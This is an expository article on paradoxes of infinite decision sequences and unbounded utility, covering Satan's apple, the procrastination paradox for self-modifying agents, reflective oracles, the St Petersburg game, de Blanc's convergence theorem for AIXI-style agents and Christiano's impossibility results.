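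Lattimore and Hutter prove that, under their conditions for the existence of a best policy, there is always a policy from which no player would gain by deviating alone. There may be several such policies. In the delay problem, an agent that looks two steps ahead could stop at every even step or at every odd step. At a stopping step, it knows that it would not stop at the next step, so waiting would earn nothing within the steps it considers. Stopping at even steps earns 1/2 and stopping at odd steps earns 2/3. Here the first player can secure the better result by waiting, but it is unclear in general how players should settle on one policy. Lattimore and Hutter see this as another reason to give an agent consistent weights.

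### A day in Hell for two in Heaven

An agent can weight dates consistently and still delay forever. An agent that doesn't discount gives every date a weight of 1 at every age, which satisfies the condition for time consistency. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) describes how such an agent could still ruin itself.

In their puzzle "Trumped", a man called Donald arrives in Purgatory, where he will stay forever unless he accepts a deal from God. If he spends the next day in Hell, he can spend the following two days in Heaven before returning to Purgatory. He accepts. As he leaves Hell that evening, God offers him two more days in Heaven for another day in Hell, which must come before any of his days in Heaven. God repeats the offer every evening.

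Suppose a day is worth 1 in Heaven, 0 in Purgatory and −1 in Hell. If Donald accepts n deals and then stops, he spends n days in Hell and 2n in Heaven, for a total value of n. Each extra deal adds 1 to his total. But if he always accepts, he spends every day in Hell and his running total falls without limit.

Now suppose Donald discounts by a factor β per day. Before the nth deal, he has 2n − 2 days in Heaven to come, starting tomorrow. Accepting turns tomorrow from Heaven into Hell, which costs 2, and makes his time in Heaven end three days later. If he treats each offer as the last, he should accept when

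β^(2n−2)(1 + β + β²) > 2

The first deal replaces a day in Purgatory instead of Heaven, but the condition comes out the same.

| Daily factor β | Deals accepted | Discounted total if he stops there | Discounted total if he never stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.89 | −10 |
| 0.99 | 20 | 8.87 | −100 |
| 0.999 | 203 | 88.7 | −1,000 |

Donald would choose the same number of deals if he planned everything on the first day. If β is below about 0.618, he declines even the first deal. As β approaches 1, the best number of deals grows without limit, like the best stopping time in the delay problem.

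Arntzenius and colleagues think Donald's mistake is to ignore the offers he will accept later. A deal that is good on its own may be worthless in combination with others, and if he will accept every later deal, accepting this one brings him no closer to Heaven. They add that the story leaves out facts he would need to choose well, such as whether God will make further offers after he declines one.

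A similar puzzle involves infinitely many offers within an hour. At 12:00, 12:30, 12:45 and so on, a bank offers Donald ten numbered roubles if he then burns the lowest-numbered one he holds. Each time he accepts, he gains nine roubles. But he burns rouble 1 at the first offer, rouble 2 at the second, and so on, so by 1:00 he has none left. Discounting by clock time would hardly matter, because only an hour passes.

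### Satan's apple

Like the delay problem, "Trumped" has a discontinuity at infinity. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* (Bartha, Barker and Hájek, 2014) introduces this term for cases in which plausible principles seem to justify every choice along the way. In "Trumped", without discounting, accepting n deals is worth n, but the limit of these choices is to accept every deal and stay in Hell.

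The main example for such agents is Satan's apple, also from Arntzenius and colleagues. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve take as many as she likes. If she takes infinitely many, God expels her from the Garden of Eden. In the version in *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010), the pieces are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on of the apple, each piece is worth its size, and expulsion is worth −10. The first ten pieces together are worth about 0.999, and taking every piece is worth 1 − 10 = −9.

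Satan argues that Eve should take the first piece whatever she does with the others. If she takes finitely many others, the first piece adds 1/2 and she still stays in the Garden. If she takes infinitely many others, God will expel her anyway, so she may as well have the extra apple. The same argument applies to every piece.

If Eve has to choose all her pieces at once, the argument fails. Arntzenius and colleagues compare her choice to choosing an outfit. If green trousers go better than any other pair with every combination of the remaining clothes, the best outfit must include them. That reasoning requires a best outfit, which must exist if the number of possible outfits is finite. Eve has no best set of pieces, because she can always improve a finite set by adding one more. But she can choose a large finite set that is nearly as good as any other.

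The case is harder when Satan offers the pieces one at a time, faster and faster, so that all the offers fit into two minutes. Suppose Eve can't commit herself in advance and is sure that her current choice won't influence later ones. Planning to stop after a million pieces doesn't help, because the next piece will still add to her total. Arntzenius and colleagues accept that Eve is then rationally required to take every piece, even though this gets her expelled.

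To make this more plausible, Arntzenius and colleagues have infinitely many advisors decide for Eve. Each sits in a separate cubicle and decides about one piece, and they all decide at the same time. Advisor 37 can't affect what the others do, so he helps Eve most by taking piece 37. If the advisors think alike, his refusal would be evidence that the others are refusing too. Evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what it indicates as well as what it causes, would count that in favour of refusing. Arntzenius and colleagues are causal decision theorists, so they count only what he can bring about.

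### The procrastination paradox

Donald and Eve have no best plan, but an agent can also delay forever when there is an obvious one. Suppose an agent wants someone to press a button and doesn't care when. It can press the button now or leave the choice to an identical successor at the next step. Pressing now is a best plan, but the agent might reason as follows:

1. If I wait, my successor will either press the button or find a proof that it will get pressed even if my successor waits.
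2. If my successor finds such a proof, what it proves is true.
3. So the button will get pressed even if I wait.

The agent therefore waits. Its successors are in the same position and reason the same way, so no one ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*.

The mistake is in step 2. To take this step inside a formal proof system T, the agent needs an axiom stating that whatever T proves is true. Applied to the statement "0 = 1", the axiom implies that T can't prove a contradiction, so T would prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a system of this kind can do that only if it is inconsistent, in which case it proves every statement.

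Restricting the axiom to statements about the button doesn't help. By Löb's theorem, if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true", then T proves φ. Let φ be "the button will get pressed even if this agent waits". An agent that assumes proofs of φ are reliable can therefore prove φ without any evidence that anyone will press the button.

Fallenstein and Soares study an agent that presses the button by default and does something else only if it finds a proof that the alternative is at least as good. If the agent uses the standard axioms of set theory, step 2 isn't available, so it finds no proof and presses the button. But the same restriction stops it from approving even a harmless change to its own program if the new version will rely on the same kind of proof. They call this the Löbian obstacle, a term from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, which studies agents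 that approve the construction of very similar agents. A solution has to let an agent rely on its successors without letting it leave everything to them.

### The paradox without proofs

The problem also arises without formal proof, for agents that predict one another using a reflective oracle, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) introduced in *Reflective Oracles*. Given a probability p and a program that may itself consult the oracle, the oracle reports whether the program returns 1 with a probability above or below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle can answer at random.

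Random answers let the oracle handle programs that refer to themselves. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it will return 1 with a probability above 0.5, then returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any fixed answer would be wrong. If the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program returns 1 with a probability of exactly 0.5, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer randomly. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano prove that an oracle can meet these conditions for all programs at once. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still relies on this result.

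In the button problem, let b_i be the probability that agent i or a later agent presses the button. Agent i uses the oracle to check b_(i+1) and presses if it is below 1. If it equals 1, pressing seems to make no difference, so the agent may press or not.

If any b_i were below 1, b_(i+1) would be below 1 too, because it covers fewer agents. Agent i would then press, which would make b_i equal to 1. So every b_i must be 1. But the oracle can assign these values even if no one presses, because it calculates b_i from agent i's action and b_(i+1). Each 1 is then justified only by the next. Value iteration without discounting has the same weakness, which is why it could leave an estimate of 5 unchanged for a prize worth 1.

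*Embedded Agency* (2019) credits reflective oracles with treating agents like any other part of their surroundings, but notes that models of rational agents built on them still have major limitations.

### Making delay costly

One reply is to require a continuous utility function, so that sufficiently late actions make little difference. Suppose pressing the button after t steps is worth γ^t. If no one presses, each agent's value must be γ times the next agent's. The agents can no longer all have a value of 1, because 1 is not γ × 1. The only bounded solution is 0. Pressing now is worth 1 and waiting is worth at most γ, so the agent presses.

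Fallenstein and Soares also use discounting in a partial solution for agents that rely on proofs. They start from an endless sequence of proof systems, each of which can prove that certain theorems of the next are true. These theorems have the form "at every time, this condition holds", where a computer can check the condition for any particular time. If such a claim is false, checking the condition at some finite time will show that it is. "Someone will eventually press the button" isn't a claim of this kind, because however long we wait without a press, someone could still press it later.

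With summable weights, if the claim that an action is at least as good as the default is false, a large enough finite part of the totals will show it, because future rewards can't add more than the remaining weight. An agent can then justify any number of changes to its program.

A continuous utility function gives the distant future almost no weight. With γ = 0.999 per year, a civilisation that flourishes for 6,905 years and then dies out has 99.9% of the value of one that flourishes forever. Raising γ lengthens that period, but it stays finite for any γ below 1. Anyone who thinks the difference between the two civilisations is enormous will not want a continuous utility function, even though it prevents the paradox.

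### Making delegation end

A different reply is that the agents' argument resembles a proof by induction with no base case. Each agent relies on the next, but no agent is sure to press the button. The argument would be sound if the succession were well-founded, meaning that delegation couldn't go on forever. For example, the first agent could start a counter at seven and require each successor to lower it by one. The agent that reaches zero can't delegate, so it presses the button, and every earlier agent was right to rely on its successor.

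Fallenstein and Soares describe a similar arrangement for proof systems. The system T_7 can prove that the theorems of T_6 are true, T_6 can do the same for T_5, and so on down to T_0, which is ordinary set theory. But an agent that starts with T_7 can justify only seven changes to its program in this way, so Fallenstein and Soares don't consider the arrangement a satisfactory solution. Starting with a higher-numbered system allows more changes, but the starting number is as arbitrary as a fixed horizon.

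*Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming* discusses a similar "procrastinator paradox". A sender transmits a bit over an unreliable channel, but only if it doesn't know that the receiver would eventually learn the bit anyway. If the sender can count on its own later messages, it has no reason to send one now. The paradox disappears if the sender assumes that it will never send a message later if it doesn't send one now. Every message then seems critical, so it sends one in every round.

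The same assumption would be disastrous for Donald if he doesn't discount, because he would treat every deal as his last and accept it. Whether an agent should assume it will have no further chances therefore depends on whether the danger is acting too often or never acting.

### Binding oneself in advance

Eve can stay in the Garden if she can bind herself to taking only the first million pieces. Donald could similarly bind himself to a fixed number of deals. Without discounting, his total has no upper limit, so no number of deals is close to best, but any positive number is better than staying in Purgatory.

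Even a tiny risk of lapsing would defeat the commitment, a point Arntzenius and colleagues credit to Jamie Dreier. If Eve has an independent one-in-ten-million chance of taking each later piece, she can expect to take 100 of the next billion, and with probability 1 she will take infinitely many in total.

Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that agents who can't bind themselves may do badly as a result without being irrational. Meacham calls the underlying idea the Binding Principle: a bad result doesn't count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. He rejects it because giving Eve a way to bind herself adds options and so changes the problem. She would do well in the new problem, but the theory could still give her bad advice in the original one.

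Meacham accepts a weaker defence, that a theory isn't at fault if every theory would need binding to avoid the bad result. But he thinks other theories can avoid it without binding. Under his "cohesive decision theory", an agent evaluates complete strategies using its initial beliefs and values, then does whatever the best strategy prescribes in its current situation. It acts as it would have bound itself to act, but needs no special willpower or earlier commitment.

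Satan's apple exposes a gap in this proposal, because Eve has no best strategy. Meacham allows any strategy that is close enough to the upper limit, so she may plan to stop after a million pieces or after a million and one. Some permissible strategy therefore supports taking each piece, and Eve could take them all. Meacham acknowledges that his theory permits her to stop but doesn't require it. He notes that the theories of Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen do require her to stop if she has already planned to.

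Cohesive decision theory can also give bad advice to an agent that won't follow through on its plan. Meacham's example is an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of a bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so the theory recommends going. Standard decision theory takes her likely lapse into account and recommends staying home.

### Judging the whole sequence

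Arntzenius and colleagues reject separate norms for sequences of choices, such as a norm that would make Eve's whole sequence irrational even if each of her choices is rational. They argue that people make decisions one at a time, so if every choice is rational, a norm for the sequence gives the agent no reason to choose differently at any point.

Arntzenius and colleagues test this view on a man called Fred, who must say "0" or "1" infinitely many times and wins a large prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects the result, so he is always indifferent between them, and he happens to say "0" every time. A norm for sequences would forbid this. They instead ask whether Fred could have formed an intention at the start to keep saying "1". If he could, his mistake was not forming it. If he couldn't, he was merely unlucky. This explanation works well for Fred, but not for Eve,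 who would have a good reason to abandon her intention at every step.

Bacon (2011) shows in *A paradox for supertask decision makers* that in some infinite sequences an agent can respond rationally to any single choice but not to all of them, even if the choices are independent. For example, suppose that at each step, pressing a button earns a reward if the agent never presses it again, and not pressing earns a reward if the agent presses it at some later step. Whatever the agent does later, one of the two actions earns the reward at the current step. But if the agent earns the reward by pressing at step 10, it never presses again, so it misses the reward at step 11. If it never presses at all, it earns nothing. No agent can therefore satisfy a norm that requires the right choice at every step.

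Philosophers use money pumps to argue that certain preferences are irrational, such as preferring a to b, b to c and c to a. A money pump is a series of trades that an agent accepts one by one and that leaves it worse off for certain. Bartha, Barker and Hájek point out that the agents in cases like Satan's apple are also open to a money pump, although their preferences have no obvious defect. They examine solutions based on binding and on modelling deliberation as a gradual process, and conclude that if those solutions fail, money-pump arguments are invalid.

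### Ruling out infinite cases

Arntzenius and colleagues call it a "craven line of retreat" to say that decision theory needn't handle infinite sequences of choices because no one will ever face one. They would accept this reply only as a last resort, since it excludes the difficult cases without explaining what they have in common.

The reply does work if the agent knows when the sequence will end. If God makes exactly 100 offers, Donald can accept them all and spend 200 days in Heaven. If the apple has finitely many pieces, Eve can eat the whole thing. If a chain of agents has a last member that must press the button, the earlier ones can safely wait.

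It doesn't work if the end is certain to come but the agent doesn't know when. Suppose Donald has a 1% chance of ceasing to exist after each day, which has the same effect on his expected total as discounting with β = 0.99. If he ignores the risk and accepts every deal that would add to his undiscounted total, he spends his whole existence in Hell, for an expected total of −100. Stopping after 20 deals would give him an expected total of about 8.9.

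Choosing again at every step can also leave an agent worse off in a problem with a fixed deadline. Meacham describes a man halfway between Damascus and Aleppo who believes that Death has predicted which city he will go to and is waiting there. Each city is an hour away, and he must reach one of them within five hours or jackals will eat him. As he walks towards one city, he becomes more confident that Death is there, so he turns back towards the other. If he follows causal decision theory at every step, he spends four hours walking back and forth and then goes to whichever city is nearer. If he could commit to one city at the start, he would reach it in an hour.

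The failure of self-trust in the procrastination paradox can also occur without an infinite future. Fallenstein and Soares show that if an agent's proof system includes the axiom that its own proofs are reliable, the agent can prove that any action is at least as good as its default. It could then justify any action, even in a problem that lasts a single step.

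## Infinite expected value from finite outcomes

An agent's expected total reward can be infinite even in a one-step problem if the possible rewards have no upper limit, though each is finite. The expectation then diverges across possible outcomes instead of over time, so discounting later rewards may not prevent it.

### The St Petersburg game

In the St Petersburg game, a seller tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The buyer gets $2 if this happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The first heads comes on toss n with probability 1/2^n and pays $2^n, so every possible toss adds $1 to the expected payoff:

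1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

The sum is infinite, but the buyer gets only $2 half of the time and has less than a 2% chance of getting more than $100. The infinite expectation comes from prizes that no seller could pay. If the seller has at most 2^20 dollars, or about $1.05 million, the game pays $21 on average. If the seller has about a billion dollars, the average rises to only $31.

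Discounting can make the expected value finite only if larger prizes take longer to arrive. If the seller makes all the tosses today and pays tomorrow, a daily discount factor of 0.9 reduces every prize by 10%, which leaves the expectation infinite. With one toss a day and payment on the day of the first heads, the expected discounted payoff is 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …, which is 9. But if the prizes quadruple with each toss instead of doubling, day n contributes 1.8^n and the expectation is infinite again.

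Another response is to value each extra dollar less as the prize grows. If utility is the base-2 logarithm of the prize, the game's expected utility is 2, the same as for a certain $4. But if the seller offers prizes of 2², 2⁴, 2⁸, 2¹⁶ and so on, their utilities are 2, 4, 8, 16, …, and the expected utility is infinite again. The same can be done for any utility function without an upper limit, provided that suitable prizes exist.

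Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, argue that even calling the game infinitely valuable is misleading. They describe Lin, who values every dollar equally. The game is worth more to her than any finite sum because, for any n, it is better than a version that stops after n tosses, which is worth n dollars. But the game always pays a finite sum, so she would not trade anything worth more than every finite sum for it. Therefore no outcome, finite or infinite, is worth exactly as much to her as the game.

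### Staking everything

An agent's expected wealth can also grow without limit even though the agent will almost surely go broke. Suppose an agent bets all its wealth every round, with a 60% chance of doubling it and a 40% chance of losing it all. Its expected wealth grows by 20% a round, so after 20 rounds it is 1.2^20, or about 38, times the starting amount.

However, the agent has any wealth left only if it has won all 20 rounds, which has a probability of 0.6^20, or about 1 in 27,000. In that case it has about 1.05 million times its starting wealth, and this one outcome accounts for the entire expectation. As the number of rounds grows, expected wealth approaches infinity, but with probability 1 the agent eventually loses everything.

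Smaller stakes reduce expected wealth but can improve the typical result.

| Share of wealth staked | Expected wealth after 20 rounds | Median wealth after 20 rounds | Effect of six wins and four losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 38.3 | 0 | wealth falls to 0 |
| 50% | 6.73 | 0.51 | wealth × 0.71 |
| 20% | 2.19 | 1.50 | wealth × 1.22 |

In the long run, the agent wins about six rounds in ten, so the last column shows what almost surely happens. If the agent stakes half its wealth each round, its expected wealth grows by 10% a round, but its actual wealth almost surely shrinks towards zero without reaching it. Staking 20% gives the fastest long-run growth and is also the best choice for an agent whose utility is the logarithm of its wealth.

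For any fixed number of rounds, staking everything gives the highest expected wealth. If the agent can stop whenever it likes and discounts by γ per round, one more round multiplies its discounted expected wealth by 1.2γ. When γ is above about 0.83, playing again always raises that expectation, but an agent that never stops ends up with nothing, which is another discontinuity at infinity. An agent that values every dollar equally isn't making a mistake by accepting a 0.004% chance of a huge fortune after 20 rounds, but its rising expected wealth doesn't mean it will probably do well.

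### When the agent considers every computable environment

An agent with broad enough uncertainty faces something like the St Petersburg game in every decision, whereas a gambler can refuse to play. One example is AIXI, which starts with a prior that assigns exponentially higher probabilities to simpler environments, as *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains.

*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) proves that such an agent cannot use expected utility to choose between policies if its utility function is unbounded in a way that a computer can detect. The theorem has three premises:

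- Every computable environment has a positive prior probability.
- Given an environment's program, a computer can calculate a positive lower bound on that environment's probability. The exact probability need not be computable.
- Utility depends only on the agent's perceptions and is computably unbounded from above. This means that for any number m, some finite series of perceptions guarantees a utility above m whatever comes later, and a program can find such a series.

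Under these premises, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If utility is also computably unbounded from below, the expected utility is always undefined. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) covers a simpler agent that submits a number to an unknown function and assigns a utility to the output. For this agent, a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

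### How payoffs outrun probabilities

A short program can describe an enormous payoff. The number 10^10 takes only a few symbols to write, and 10^(10^10) takes only a few more. Suppose each extra exponent adds 20 bits to the program, which makes the environment about a million times less likely. The payoff grows by far more than a factor of a million, so payoff times probability increases with each exponent.

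A prior could penalise towers of powers more heavily, so the proof needs payoffs that grow too fast for any computable penalty to offset. Number all computer programs, and let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs outputs. B exceeds every computable function f infinitely often. If it did not, B(n) would never be more than f(n) plus some constant c. But someone could write a program that finds its own number n and outputs f(n) + c + 1. B(n) would have to be at least as large as this output, which is a contradiction.

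De Blanc turns each program that outputs a number into an environment. The environment repeats everything the agent has perceived so far, then shows it perceptions worth at least that number. Because a computer can carry out this conversion, the second premise implies that there is a computable function q such that each environment built from the first n programs has a probability of at least 1/q(n). Whenever B(n) exceeds q(n), the payoff of one of these environments times its probability is at least 1. This happens infinitely often, so the expectation contains infinitely many terms of at least 1 and cannot converge.

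The agent's actions don't affect these environments, so the problem affects every policy. Experience doesn't help either, because each environment predicts the agent's past perceptions with certainty, so those perceptions can never make it less likely.

Discounting alone does not keep expected utility finite either, because an environment can deliver its huge payoff at the next step. If no payoff at step t could exceed 2^t in any environment, a discount factor below 1/2 would keep expected utility finite, but only because the discounted total would then have the same upper limit in every environment.

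The theorem doesn't apply to rewards between 0 and 1 with summable weights, for the same reason. The discounted total can't exceed the sum of the weights in any environment, so neither can its average over environments. Without discounting, the expected total can be infinite even if rewards stay between 0 and 1 and every environment eventually stops giving them. For example, one environment could give a reward of 1 per step for a thousand steps and then nothing, while others do the same for as many steps as the number each program outputs. The expected total can also be infinite for an agent that doesn't know its risk of ending.

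### Utility functions for universal agents

Wyeth and Hutter require AIXI's utility function to be continuous so that a best policy exists. If there are finitely many actions and observations, this also keeps expected utility finite, because every continuous utility function is then bounded. If one had no upper limit, there would be histories with utilities above 1, 2, 3 and so on. Some of these would share longer and longer beginnings, and so approach a single history. Utility would have no upper limit near that history, which contradicts continuity.

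A utility function can give every history a finite value and still fail this test. Suppose the agent's utility is the number of the step at which it first sees a certain signal, or 0 if it never does. The values have no upper limit, and a program can output the value as soon as the signal appears, so the function is computably unbounded. It is discontinuous because histories with later and later signals approach the history with no signal, which has a utility of 0.

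Using a general utility function also requires handling programs that stop making predictions. AIXI's prior includes such programs because no algorithm can identify and remove them all. The usual interpretation is that the agent dies when the predictions stop and receives no further rewards. Wyeth and Hutter suggest treating the stop as ignorance about what happens next. They evaluate this ignorance with a Choquet integral, which here amounts to assuming the worst possible continuation.

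The interpretation can change which policy is best. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, the agent can choose a reward of 1 at each step, or a reward of 2 with a 1/2 chance that the predictions stop before it arrives. Step t has weight 2^(−t).

| Policy | Value if a stop means death | Value if a stop means ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always choose 2 | 2/3 | 4/3 |

If a stop means ignorance rather than death, the agent still counts on a reward of at least 1 per step afterwards, because that is the lowest reward in this environment, so the risky policy does better. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that such stops tend to coincide with death, so the usual interpretation of them as death may make an agent cautious for no good reason. Changing the interpretation doesn't solve the problem with unbounded utility, however, because the Choquet integral can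 also be infinite.

### The airtight Dutch book

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent considers favourable individually but that together guarantee a loss. In 1999 the philosopher Vann McGee constructed what he called an airtight Dutch book against agents with unbounded utility. Arntzenius and colleagues present it as a series of offers to someone who values every dollar equally. A fair coin is tossed until it lands tails, and each column of the table gives the gain or loss if the first tails comes on that toss.

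| | Toss 1 | Toss 2 | Toss 3 | Toss 4 | Expected value of the bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | |
| Bet 1 | +$3 | | | | +$1.50 |
| Bet 2 | −$4 | +$9 | | | +$0.25 |
| Bet 3 | | −$10 | +$21 | | +$0.125 |
| Bet 4 | | | −$22 | +$45 | +$0.0625 |
| Bet 5 | | | | −$46 | +$0.03125 |
| All bets | −$1 | −$1 | −$1 | −$1 | |

Bet 5 also pays $93 if the first tails comes on toss 5, and the offers continue this way forever. Each new bet risks $1 more than the previous bet could win. It loses twice as often as it wins, but the prize is more than twice the amount at risk, so the bet is still favourable.

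Someone who takes every bet loses $1 whenever the coin lands tails, because the next bet always loses the previous bet's winnings plus $1. Bet 1 also loses $1 if the coin never lands tails, so the loss is certain. The expected values of the separate bets add up to $2, but the expected value of taking them all is −$1.

Finite sets of these bets are favourable, though not very attractive. The first N bets have an expected value of $(2 − 1/2^N). With the first ten, there is about a 99.8% chance of losing $1, a 0.1% chance of breaking even and a 0.1% chance of winning $3,069. As with staking everything, adding bets makes the prize larger but less likely, and with infinitely many bets there is no prize.

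Bounded utility blocks the argument because each gain has to be more than double the last. If no gain can be worth more than 1,000 units of utility, the seller can make the first eight offers, but the ninth would need a gain of 1,533. The eight bets have a positive expected value and don't guarantee a loss.

### Denying that infinite sets of bets show irrationality

Arntzenius and colleagues argue that an agent that judges each bet favourable is not committed to judging infinitely many of them favourable together, just as Eve can want each piece of Satan's apple without wanting all of them. Taking some finite number of bets is better than taking none, and taking none is better than taking them all, but there is no best number to take.

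Some sets of bets cannot even be ranked this way. If the agent takes only the odd-numbered bets, adding up their expected values bet by bet gives about $1.67. But if the gains and losses are added toss by toss, each weighted by its probability, the running total keeps swinging between about $1.67 and −$1.33. Arntzenius and colleagues accept that this set has no definite expected value.

They also argue that unbounded utility is not the real cause of the problem. Suppose the seller splits each bet into many small ones and offers each to a different person, who risks $1 to win more than $2. Every person expects to gain, even if their utility is bounded, and so does the seller. A simpler case involves no chance. Suppose an endless line of people are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. If person 1 gives $1 to person 0, person 2 gives $2 to person 1, and so on, everyone ends up $1 richer.

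*Trust in Bayes* (Yudkowsky, 2008) makes a similar reply to McGee. The payoff from all the bets is not the limit of the payoffs from finite sets of them, so the right decision about all the bets need not be the limit of the right decisions about finite sets. The commenter Neel Krishnaswami objected that this means no longer choosing by expected value exactly where McGee's argument applies, and accepting a sure loss as rational.

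This reply deals with infinite sets of bets, but it doesn't help with de Blanc's theorem, where a single policy already has no finite expected utility. Russell and Isaacs show that unbounded utility can also lead to a sure loss in only two decisions. For example, Lin has a ticket for a St Petersburg game that nobody has played yet. Someone across town offers to swap it for a ticket to a separate St Petersburg game and add $100. The trip costs only $50, so she goes. When she arrives, she learns that the other ticket has won $16, and she keeps her own because it is worth more to her than $116. She would have refused whatever finite prize the other ticket had won, so she could have known in advance that she would spend $50 for nothing.

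Lin's preferences violate what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. The principle applies to any list of possibilities, even an infinite one, where each has a positive chance and exactly one will turn out to be true. If one option is at least as good as another given each possibility, the principle requires it to be at least as good overall. Lin prefers her own ticket given any result for the other, and the other given any result for her own, but she can't prefer each ticket to the other overall.

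### A contradiction without utilities

A St Petersburg game can conflict with simple assumptions about preference even if the prizes have no numerical values. *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* (Christiano, 2022) starts with a series of prizes, each more than twice as good as the last, so an agent prefers a coin toss between nothing and the next prize to the current prize for certain.

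Now suppose a lottery gives a 1/2 chance of nothing, a 1/4 chance of prize 1, a 1/8 chance of prize 2, and so on. We replace each outcome with a coin toss between nothing and the next prize (prize 1 if the original outcome was nothing). Every replacement is an improvement, so the new lottery should be better. But the chance of nothing is still 1/2, the chance of prize 1 is half of 1/2, the chance of prize 2 is half of 1/4, and so on. These are the same probabilities as before, so the lottery would have to be better than itself.

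Christiano's stronger result uses outcomes that can be arbitrarily good or arbitrarily bad. Suppose a lottery gives +1 with probability 1/2, −3 with probability 1/4, +9 with probability 1/8, −27 with probability 1/16, and so on. Weighted by their probabilities, these outcomes contribute

+0.5, −0.75, +1.125, −1.6875, …

Grouping the outcomes in pairs from the start turns the lottery into a mixture of smaller lotteries, each worse than nothing. If the first outcome is left on its own and the rest are paired, every part is better than nothing. An agent that accepts that a mixture of good lotteries can't be bad, and that a mixture of bad ones can't be good, would therefore have to both want the whole lottery and avoid it. This result is harder to dismiss than the first because it compares each part only with a fixed outcome.

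### Bounding utility

Christiano calls rejecting unbounded utility by far the easiest way out, and de Blanc suggests it may be the simplest. A bounded utility function gives every policy a finite expected utility under any prior. It also rules out the St Petersburg game with payoffs in utility, the airtight Dutch book and both of Christiano's contradictions.

But bounding utility limits how much risk any improvement can justify. Suppose utility runs from 0 to 1 and an agent already expects 0.99. It will turn down a 98% chance of any improvement, however large, if the other 2% is a chance of the worst outcome. Arntzenius and colleagues give the example of Methuselah, who would swap a certain $1 for any chance of extending his life, however small, if the extension were long enough. His preferences seem coherent, but they require unbounded utility. If a dollar is worth 1 unit to him, a one-in-a-million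 chance can be worth more only if some extension is worth over a million units, and smaller chances require proportionally larger values, without limit.

Russell and Isaacs report that McGee found it "altogether unreasonable" to think that utility should have a limit. He argued that if it did, a person would have to prefer a Snickers bar today to a thousand years of happiness that start far enough in the future. This assumes the bar adds the same amount of utility however happy the person's future is.

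Bounded utility also doesn't guarantee a best plan. *Trust in Bayes* illustrates this with a version of the delay problem in which the payoff never exceeds $1, but the agent can always get a larger one by waiting another day.

Russell and Isaacs propose a weaker condition, Limitedness, which rules out any infinite series of prospects each at least twice as good as the last, relative to some baseline. It still allows one option to be infinitely better than another. For example, someone could prefer any chance of going to the aquarium, however small, to a guaranteed trip to the park, and consider the park only to break ties. Russell and Isaacs represent such preferences with an ordered list of bounded utilities, in which a later entry matters only if all the earlier ones are equal. Limitedness therefore allows an agent to care infinitely more about today than tomorrow, infinitely more about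 tomorrow than the day after, and so on forever, but not to care infinitely more about each day than about the one before. Russell and Isaacs call this asymmetry surprising and have no independent intuition to support it.

### Narrowing the prior

Another option is to keep unbounded utility and make large payoffs sufficiently unlikely. Several replies to *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* make this point. Suppose utility is always a whole number, 0 or more, and the probability of getting at least N is at most 1/N². Expected utility is then at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, or about 1.64. It also stays finite as the agent learns, because evidence with a prior probability of p can multiply any outcome's probability by at most 1/p.

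This avoids Christiano's contradictions because the agent never has to consider the lotteries that cause them. It still allows infinitely many outcomes and any finite combination of acceptable lotteries, and excludes only some infinite combinations.

The 1/N² rule makes the agent treat some simple hypotheses as extraordinarily unlikely just because so much is at stake. A promise of 10^100 units starts with a probability of at most 10^(−200). To give the promise an even chance of being kept, the agent would need evidence about 10^200 times more likely if the promise were true than if it were false. Christiano replied that his own uncertainty about the world already seems to diverge like a St Petersburg game, at least for quantities like the expected number of happy people. If he is right, excluding such lotteries would require him to change his beliefs, not just avoid strange bets.

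The conclusion of De Blanc's theorem also fails for some unbounded utility functions that no computer can compute. His example values a series of perceptions by the length of the shortest program that produces it. If the nth program has prior weight 2^(−n), this length grows only about as fast as the logarithm of n, so expected utility is finite. The example shows that the computability premise is necessary, but it is hard to see why anyone would want this utility function.

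### Weakening expected utility

An agent could instead keep its beliefs and its unbounded utility, and give up part of the rule for combining them. Treating all infinitely good lotteries as incomparable avoids Christiano's first contradiction, but the agent then has no reason to accept an extra dollar in every world, or to double the probability of every good world. Ignoring very small probabilities also avoids the contradiction, but mixing several lotteries can then reverse a preference by pushing the probability of an outcome below the cutoff.

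A more selective approach compares two options in each possible situation and averages the differences, much like comparing reward streams by subtracting their running totals. By this method, a St Petersburg ticket plus $1 is better than the same ticket alone, because the difference is always $1. But the method can't compare tickets for two separate games, because the expected difference between their prizes is undefined. Lin would still need another rule to decide whether to make the trip.

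Christiano suggests that people committed to unbounded utility take the more drastic step of no longer using probabilities to describe uncertainty and working directly with preferences over uncertain situations. He doesn't develop a replacement, and he later became more sympathetic to giving up his assumptions about mixtures instead.

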